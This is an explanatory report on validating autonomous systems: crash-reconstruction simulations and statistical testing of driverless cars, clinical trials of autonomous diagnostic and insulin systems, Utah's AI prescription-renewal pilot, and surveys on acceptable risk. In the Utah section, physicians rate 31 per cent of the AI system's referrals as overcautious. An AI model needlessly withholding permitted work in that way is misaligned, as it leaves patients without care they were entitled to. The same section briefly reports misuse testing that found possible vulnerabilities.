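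However many scenarios there are, someone has to argue that they cover the operational design domain. Coverage scores can mislead because they depend on how finely the testers divide up traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", are enough for a perfect score on one of its measures. It also distinguishes coverage from completeness, and leaves metrics for completeness to future research. A database may account for every minute of its recordings and still lack events that nobody recorded. *scenario.center* (2024) reports that its developers can argue for completeness in a particular application but can only approximate it for a whole database.

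Waymo also used its test drivers' takeovers to look for gaps in its scenarios. When a driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed, the company could check whether its scenarios already included that kind of event. This is a sensible test, but it can find only the kinds of events that test cars have already encountered.

### The fatal crashes in Chandler

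Testers can reconstruct real crashes instead of inventing scenarios. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Chandler overlaps with the area where Waymo ran driverless taxis. The researchers, all from Waymo, obtained usable records for 91 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why.

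The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the simulated Waymo system. They left out motorcycles, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers, as well as roads without a suitable map or with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

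If the original driver was speeding and the Waymo system keeps to the limit, the system may reach the junction after the danger has passed, and the simulation would not test how it reacts. The researchers therefore shifted the system's starting point so that the two road users would collide if neither reacted. They started the system early enough to settle into its normal driving before the other road user came within sensor range. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

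As initiator, the system avoided all 52 collisions without any emergency manoeuvre. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39. Three were unchanged, all of them cases where another vehicle hit it from behind. The other four were less severe, and all four involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In one of them, its speed at impact fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In another, involving a motorcyclist, the risk fell only from 48 to 37 per cent.

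The result for initiators is less impressive than it sounds, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and developers design automated cars not to do these things. The simulations confirm that the software follows its design in these places, but they do not rule out other dangerous behavior. Scanlon and colleagues also note that an automated system may cause collisions in ways that humans do not.

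The responder result has a different weakness, because its sample includes only cases in which the human failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers face 10,000 dangerous left turns and have fatal crashes in 39 of them. A machine might prevent 32 of those crashes but cause about 50 new ones if it crashed fatally in one of every 200 of the other 9,961 turns. A study of fatal crashes excludes the encounters that humans survived, so it cannot show that the machine is safer overall.

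Some assumptions were cautious, such as having the other road user never brake or swerve. Others probably helped the system. The reconstructions mostly lacked surrounding traffic, which might have hidden a turning car from the sensors. The sensor model represented average rather than poor performance, and the police recorded dry roads in every case where they noted the surface.

### A driver who never looks away

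Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, tired or distracted, so doing better than them is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares Waymo's system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo, which first released the study in 2022, calls this model NIEON.

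The model's reaction time comes from work by Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo. A driver begins with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning. As evidence builds up that it won't, the driver abandons the expectation and acts. How long this takes depends on how quickly the situation becomes clear, so the model has no fixed reaction time. The researchers fitted it to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. After reacting, the modelled driver brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and may also swerve.

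A one-second lapse in attention can cause a serious crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. An attentive driver who reacts in one second and brakes as the model does stops about 3 metres short. If the driver is looking at a phone and reacts one second later, the car hits the pedestrian at about 60 km/h. The average human crash rate includes crashes caused by such lapses, and the model has no lapses, so the model is a stricter benchmark than average human driving. Scanlon and colleagues stress that no driver in the population performs as consistently as the model.

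They left out the three rear-end collisions and the 20 responder cases in which the Waymo system had avoided the conflict by driving normally. In the remaining 16, only an emergency manoeuvre could help:

| | Waymo system | Attentive driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

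A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. Injury risk is more informative. It was lower for the Waymo system in all six cases where the modelled driver crashed, mainly because the system reacted earlier. In three of those cases, the modelled driver had not reacted at all before impact.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because the modelled driver takes over from the Waymo system once a conflict has begun, starting at the system's speed and position. If the system approached a junction too fast, the modelled driver would also be going too fast, and both might crash. In one case, the original human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the Waymo system drove at the limit. The modelled driver started at this higher speed and had a higher injury risk than the original driver. A careful and competent driver, the standard in British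 law, would also anticipate danger, which this comparison does not measure.

A related effect appeared in Waymo's larger test programme. A new software release braked earlier than the previous one and had more simulated collisions. The comparison with the reference driver showed only one more, partly because the earlier braking also changed when the reference driver started to react. A benchmark that changes with the system under test may hide that the system has become worse in how it gets into dangerous situations.

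### Importance sampling

Reconstructed crashes do not show how often a system will crash in ordinary traffic. Simulating ordinary traffic would eventually give a crash rate, but almost all the computing would go into uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the crash count to account for how rare those events are in ordinary traffic.

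Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins is very tight, and the car crashes in a tenth of the tight ones and in no others. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. A million ordinary simulations would produce about ten crashes. If the tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins tight, 1,000 simulations produce about 50 crashes. Tight cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common as in traffic, so each crash counts for only 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is:

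50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001

This estimate is again one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, but it uses a thousandth of the simulations and is based on more crashes. In general, the tester weights each crash by P/q, where P is the probability of the encounter in real traffic and q is its probability in the test.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided q is above zero wherever a crash is possible. A single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that makes it crash in one of every 100,000 cut-ins that are not tight. The fault doubles the true crash rate, but the 500 ordinary cut-ins in the test have a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it. The method saves effort by concentrating on dangers the tester suspects, so it is poor at finding others. The estimate also depends on P. If tight cut-ins are five times as common as the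 tester thinks, the estimate is five times too low.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In real traffic, many vehicles can each change speed or lane at any moment. The weight of an encounter is the product of the weights for every step. If the tester halves or doubles the probability of an action at each of 100 steps, the encounters' weights can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and a few encounters dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found it better to leave the traffic natural most of the time and make another vehicle behave dangerously only at a few selected moments.

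In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the moments. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and gradually favours those that led to higher rewards. Here the reward was higher when the crash estimate varied less. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because nearly all of its data come from moments when no crash was possible, and it learns too little from the few informative ones. The "dense" version removes the uncritical moments and joins up the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

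The trained network watches the nearby vehicle that currently poses the greatest danger and sets the probability that it will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other vehicles behave as in recorded traffic. Feng and colleagues counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
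| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the short motorway, the method was checked against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed once in about 6 million tests, compared with once in about 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. Nobody could run the same check on the tracks, because 25 million drives would take centuries.

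The track tests used a real Lincoln running open-source driving software in virtual traffic. They therefore included real steering and braking, but probably reveal little about whether the car would have detected real vehicles in rain or low sun. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. They use "unbiased" to mean agreement with their simulated ordinary traffic. Their method greatly reduces the testing needed to find the crash rate in that traffic, but does not show how close that rate is to the rate on a real street.

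### From the simulator to the road

In the cut-in example, the simulator gave one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. Suppose the sun dazzles the real camera once in 10,000 cut-ins, and the car then crashes half the time. This adds five crashes per 100,000 cut-ins, so the real rate is six times the simulated one. If the simulated camera is never dazzled, running more simulations will not reveal the difference. Waymo says it validates its simulated sensors against recorded sensor data. This is good evidence that they are accurate in common conditions, but weaker evidence for rare ones.

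A simulation also has to account for how other road users would react. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem in Waymo's simulations of what its car would have done if the test driver had not taken over. The simulated car may brake harder than the test driver did, while the recorded car behind keeps to its old path and drives straight through it. Waymo then has to replace the recording with a model of how the driver behind would have reacted. The reaction time in that model can determine whether the event counts as a crash. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and brake equally hard, the driver behind stops in time with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds but not with one of 1.5 seconds.

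Programs that generate dangerous traffic can make simulated drivers behave unrealistically. In real crashes, drivers usually brake harder as the collision approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that vehicles from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking better, although CrashSim's developers made the comparison themselves. Testing against vehicles that never brake may lead engineers to fix problems that rarely arise on the road.

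Developers who fix every failure in a set of scenarios and then run the same set again can also tune a system to its tests, often without meaning to. Scanlon and colleagues warn of this risk for the small Chandler sample. Drawing new concrete scenarios from the same ranges after each release would help, and an outside body could keep a secret set, but neither measure would reveal a kind of scenario that nobody has listed.

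A more direct check is to give the same driving software the same task in a simulator and in a physical vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which describes itself as the first attempt to quantify the difference, did this and found a measurable gap. It also cites work by Codevilla and colleagues in which two networks with similar error rates on recorded images differed greatly in how well they drove. Small errors can accumulate once a network's steering determines which images it receives next. Simulated driving is therefore a better test than recorded images, though it does not fully predict physical driving.

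Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four kinds of test: pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual elements, and fully physical driving. The comparison separates differences in how the vehicle moves, what it perceives and how it behaves, so engineers can see which part of a simulator needs work. Because the tests used a small vehicle indoors, they cannot show how well a company's simulator predicts crashes of full-size taxis in a city. *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* (2026) describes a process that moves in stages from a digital copy of the surroundings to the real world, adjusting both the driving system and the simulator. Agreement between simulation and reality after such adjustments is convincing only if it also holds in places that were not used to make them.

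*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to decide whether a system is ready. The new United Nations rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible.

This will be harder to show for learned world models, which are neural networks that generate the simulation. Such a model learns from recorded driving to predict the next camera images, given the car's actions. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video for several cameras at once. The images can look convincing even if a braking car stops in an impossibly short distance. A world model trained on the same recordings as the driving system may also lack the same rare events, such as a child in an unusual coat. An independent tester could check the model's fidelity by recreating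 real encounters that the developers had not used in training and seeing whether the driving system makes the same mistakes in the simulation as in the real encounters. There are very few recordings of serious collisions to use for this comparison.

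## Clinical trials: systems that diagnose or treat without a doctor's decision

Researchers can test an autonomous medical system's decisions on patients who have agreed to take part, and compare the results with a more accurate diagnosis or with ordinary treatment. Because the patients are real, researchers don't have to show that a simulation is realistic, as car makers do when they simulate encounters too dangerous to test on pedestrians. But these trials are usually small and short, and each one applies to only one version of a system doing one task.

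### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. The IDx-DR system analyses photographs of the retina in a primary-care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. No clinician reads the images. If the system reports disease, an eye specialist examines the patient and can correct a false alarm. Nobody checks a negative result, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening.

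Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites in the United States. None had an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

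To establish who had the disease, certified photographers took a second set of images with a stereoscopic camera that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also scanned each retina for swelling. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's results. The trial therefore compared IDx-DR with experts who had much better images than the system used.

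IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased people whom a test finds) was 87.2 per cent after a small statistical adjustment. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. After they corrected for this, the specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test clears) was 90.7 per cent. The system could grade the images of 819 (96.1 per cent) of the 852 people with a complete reference grading.

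Both results exceeded their preset targets, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could be below the target. Another 40 people had no complete reference grading. If IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7 per cent.

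How many patients these error rates affect depends on how common the disease is. Among the participants whom the researchers recruited without looking for high blood sugar, about 19 per cent had it. For 10,000 people who all receive a result, the trial's figures imply:

| | 10% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 872 | 1,744 |
| Disease missed | 128 | 256 |
| Wrongly referred | 837 | 744 |
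| Share of referred people who have the disease | 51% | 70% |
| Share of cleared people who have the disease | 1.5% | 3.4% |

At a prevalence of 20 per cent, the confidence interval runs from 176 to 364 missed cases. Most of these would probably be less advanced, since IDx-DR detected all 16 participants with the most severe form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. When the researchers also used the scans to define such a threat, IDx-DR detected 47 of 51. In practice, about 390 of the 10,000 would get no result. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people with ungradable images had the disease, so a clinic should refer such patients and not treat them as healthy.

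An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to the stricter reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and the less selected patients. A developer relying on the laboratory score would have expected 60 missed cases in the right-hand column instead of 256.

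The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its views on the endpoints and statistics before the trial. It authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as the first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the system, now called LumineticsCore, went through the De Novo process for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, much the same group as in the trial.

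### Later studies of retinal screening

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) summarises several later studies. Heydon and colleagues ran another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English national programme, and it found 95.7 per cent of the cases that needed referral. This result cannot be compared directly with that of IDx-DR, because the two studies used different patients and different definitions of disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a third system, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS.

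These studies measure accuracy, but a screening test helps only people who take it. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomised young people with diabetes and found that autonomous screening raised the completion rate to 100 per cent. Wider reach can matter more than accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, and 500 of them visit a specialist who finds 73 per cent of cases, or 365. A primary care test that reaches 800 of them with the sensitivity of IDx-DR finds 698. The people it identifies still have to see a specialist for treatment, and neither an accuracy study nor a completion rate measures how many keep their sight.

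*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's claim that over 1,000 clinics have used LumineticsCore. According to the paper, the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which is exceptional. This closes part of the liability gap without a new law, at least for clinics that sign such a contract.

### Closed-loop insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, and too much can make them unconscious. A closed-loop system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump without approval from the patient or a doctor. Tandem's Control-IQ system predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead. It reduces or stops the insulin if it predicts a low level. If it predicts a high level, it can give an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only part of the calculated amount. Users still have to enter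 their meals.

These limits work somewhat like the runtime monitors for cars and aircraft. If the sensor reads far too high, the pump will deliver unneeded insulin, but the hourly limit gives the patient more time to notice. Stopping the pump is safe only for a while, because a patient without insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Brown and colleagues published a randomised trial of Control-IQ, a closed-loop insulin system, in 2019. A review, *New closed-loop insulin systems*, describes it as the longest randomised closed-loop study up to then. The trial assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, or by 2.4 hours a day, while the other group's stayed at 59 per cent. The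 closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose. Everyone completed the study.

Both groups had a pump and a sensor, and the researchers assigned the automatic control at random, so the difference is good evidence that the control caused the improvement. The researchers measured time in range with the same kind of sensor that the system uses for its decisions, so a systematic sensor error could make the control look better than it was. However, average blood sugar measured by a blood test (HbA1c) also improved.

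Later studies also found a benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, an analysis of seven randomised trials, found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* used Tandem's own database of users and found that time in range rose by more than 10 percentage points in over 9,000 people and stayed higher all year. That study had no comparison group and included only people with twelve consecutive months of use, so it left out anyone who stopped using the system, including after being harmed. The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, also through the De Novo process.

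### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Utah was letting an AI system from Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company so that the state can learn from the results, and it agreed to do so for Doctronic together with the agency that licenses doctors.

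The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and decides whether to renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human doctor, and the system must refer complex or contradictory cases to one.

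The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A renewal often depends on noticing a change since the last visit, such as in the kidney function of a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban, which was on the agreed drug list.

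The agreement makes up for some of this by reducing supervision in stages. A physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy, then the next 1,000 afterwards, and finally a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later tightened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and it removed two drugs, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. By the formula for failure-free tests, 250 renewals without a harmful error would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 83 renewals.

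After roughly three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Where its system and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities. Physicians still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the absence of incidents is little evidence of how the system would perform without them.

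TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9 per cent. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious. Without supervision, the system would therefore have sent about 65 of every 1,000 requests to the pharmacy when a physician would have wanted more information first. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, but the figures do not show how many.

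Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97 per cent after a secondary review, but does not explain what the review involved. The difference could matter because Utah requires at least 95 per cent agreement before supervision becomes lighter in a newer pilot, in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Doctronic's system would meet that threshold at 97 per cent but not at 91.

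Physicians also judged the renewals from information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician may not have known about it either and would have agreed with the renewal. Two car sensors that miss the same pedestrian have the same weakness. Having a second clinician interview a sample of patients from scratch would be a better check.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. In October, the state announced three more health pilots. It will also use outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*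 (Stevens, 2026). *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) identifies one of the three as the acne pilot, in which the system may issue first prescriptions as well as renewals.

The FDA has been much less involved with this system than with IDx-DR. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency said in January that the matter was outside its remit, and *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it has signalled no plans to intervene. The system that renews heart medicines therefore began with a study of a different task, whereas IDx-DR needed a pivotal trial to read retinal photographs. Renewing prescriptions may well be the less risky decision, but nobody has tested this in a comparative trial.

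### What a trial can miss

Trials are too small to find rare harms. Even if all 168 people in the 2019 insulin trial had used Control-IQ, they would have used it for 84 years in total. Finding no cases of a particular serious harm in that time would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 28 years of use. A randomised trial of prescription renewals would have the same problem. If 1 per cent of patients normally went to hospital because of their medicines during the trial, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 1.5 per cent.

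New populations can differ from the people in the original trial. Only 12 of the 819 participants in IDx-DR's main analysis were Asian, so the finding that race had no significant effect on accuracy is weak evidence about Asian patients. Cloudy lenses affected 48 per cent of the participants whose results the researchers could not analyse and 10 per cent of the others, which suggests that the system is less useful for people with cataracts.

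*Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a trial by Wadwa and colleagues with 102 children aged two to six. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose by about 13 percentage points with Control-IQ and by 1 point with standard care. There were two episodes of severe low glucose among the 68 children using Control-IQ and one among the 34 receiving standard care, which is the same rate. One child in the Control-IQ group also had ketoacidosis. The trial supports the benefit in this age group but is far too small to compare the dangers.

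A trial also tests a fixed version of the software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the makers of IDx-DR ran at eight sites when they adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two. Doctronic, by contrast, proposes to update its system regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it further, so the version that eventually renews prescriptions alone may differ from the one that physicians reviewed. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

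Delegating one decision can affect the rest of a patient's care. An ophthalmologist checking for retinopathy may also notice signs of glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not look for. It did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had the disease. A patient with a negative result may also skip a full eye examination. A doctor who sees a patient to renew a prescription may discover an unrelated problem. But a patient who cannot get an appointment may stop taking the medicine, so a fair comparison has to include people who currently go without care.

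### Clinicians as the benchmark

Utah judges Doctronic's system mainly by how often physicians agree with it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) criticises using clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, as a primary benchmark for clinical AI, because that benchmark may not suit new or unforeseen situations. A system like AI Clinician, the sepsis adviser, could match doctors' recorded decisions and still fail when the right dose depends on something that was not recorded.

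Clinicians can also be wrong. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of the cases identified by the same grading scale. If the trial had treated such an ophthalmologist's opinion as the truth, it would have counted many of IDx-DR's correct detections as false alarms. The 91 per cent agreement rate in Utah is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree about the same patient.

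The main argument for judging a system against clinicians is that clinicians are the alternative. If ophthalmologists find 73 per cent of cases and a machine finds 87 per cent, rejecting the machine because it misses 13 per cent could leave more people with untreated disease. This argument is sound when both assess the same patients and their diagnoses are checked against an independent standard. Abràmoff and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions, although their figures for ophthalmologists come from other studies. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz calls his system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published comparison of prescription renewals supports this claim.

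Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, also cited by TechTarget, suggests common standards of readiness for clinical AI, similar to the licensing of doctors. This would avoid measuring each system against whichever clinicians happen to review it. But an exam tests only a sample of what a doctor must do. Examiners can reasonably assume that a person who passes also has many ordinary abilities that nobody tested, such as noticing that a patient is confused. A learned system may lack these abilities, so its exam would have to cover far more.

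## Surveys and experiments with people: accepted risk and human supervision

Utah's regulators at first had physicians review every renewal, assuming that a physician would notice the system's mistakes. Rules for driverless cars often depend on an assumption about how much risk the public will tolerate from a machine. Researchers study tolerated risk mostly with surveys, and human supervision mostly with experiments in driving simulators.

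### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about the risk of dying in traffic. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. The researchers randomly gave half of them a questionnaire about human-driven vehicles and the other half the same questionnaire about self-driving ones, so nobody had to compare the two directly. Each item stated a risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents answered "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

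In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the calculation and repeat the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For each risk, they calculated the share of respondents who found it easy to accept or fully acceptable, then fitted a curve to these shares to find the risk that a given share would accept. In Tianjin, half the respondents accepted one death a year per 480,000 people from human drivers, but only one per 2 million from self-driving vehicles, about a quarter of the risk. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the accepted risk from human drivers was 4.7 times that from self-driving vehicles in China and 5.5 times in South Korea. This calculation is the basis for the claim that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

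The same respondents rejected the risk they already face on the road. China's actual death rate was about one per 5,300 people a year, roughly 90 times what half of them accepted from human drivers. Self-driving vehicles would have to be 376 times as safe as current traffic in China, and 38 times as safe in South Korea, for half of respondents to accept them. People put up with the current risk because they need to travel. The answers may depend on the choices offered. The risks of death on the list ran from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, so a respondent who set their limit near the middle would have rejected China's actual risk. The ratio between the two questionnaires' results is more credible than either figure alone, because both groups saw the same list.

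Liu, Wang and Vincent described a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver to 120 young Koreans. They rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 on a ten-point scale, about the same as another group had rated the risk of a human-driven taxi. A self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.0, so a fivefold improvement in safety raised the rating by just 0.6 points. Respondents may have noticed that the taxi was safer without paying much attention to how much safer.

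### Overconfidence and distrust

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked why people demand such a high level of safety from self-driving cars. In their first study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel said how much safer than the average driver a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. All participants also estimated how many accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did.

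The median answer to this last question was 66 per cent. Only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average, the level at which RAND, based on its scenarios, recommended allowing such cars. People who thought more highly of their own driving wanted the car to be safer. A second study, with 896 people, used percentiles instead, and the average respondent claimed to drive more safely than 72 per cent of the country. At most of the higher safety levels, people in both studies were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human.

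If overconfidence caused the high demands on self-driving cars, correcting it should lower them. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall detectably, so overconfidence may not be the main cause. Distrust of machines seems to matter separately. In two experiments with students, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that lower trust, rather than fear, accounted for the lower acceptance of the risk.

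Some of this is less irrational than it looks, because a careful driver would be less safe after switching to a car that is only 10 per cent safer than the average driver. People also appear to object to particular ways of being harmed. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 per cent of the time to one that failed 1 per cent of the time but had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. People may react the same way to a fleet that prevents many ordinary crashes but causes a few strange ones.

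These surveys do not give a regulator an acceptance criterion. Shariff and colleagues asked about willingness to ride, but pedestrians have no such choice. Neither group of researchers asked about a fleet that halves deaths overall but kills more pedestrians. Most respondents had also never been in a driverless car, so they were predicting how they would feel in one.

Public attitudes to self-driving vehicles have changed less than the technology. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, after a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. In the American Automobile Association's survey of early 2025, about six in ten drivers were still afraid, and 13 per cent said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. By then, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

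Riding in an autonomous car may change how much people trust it. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who are nervous at first, soon relax, and may then trust the car too much. Comparing riders with other people would exaggerate the effect, because those who already trusted the cars are more likely to have tried one. Researchers could avoid this by offering free rides to a random half of a sample and surveying everyone later. They would then know whether riding increases trust, but not whether the car is safe enough to justify that trust.

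### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest survey of opinion about driverless cars, asked whom a car should kill when it cannot avoid killing somebody. It collected 39.6 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either hit three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. Visitors usually judged 13 dilemmas in a session, and the website varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

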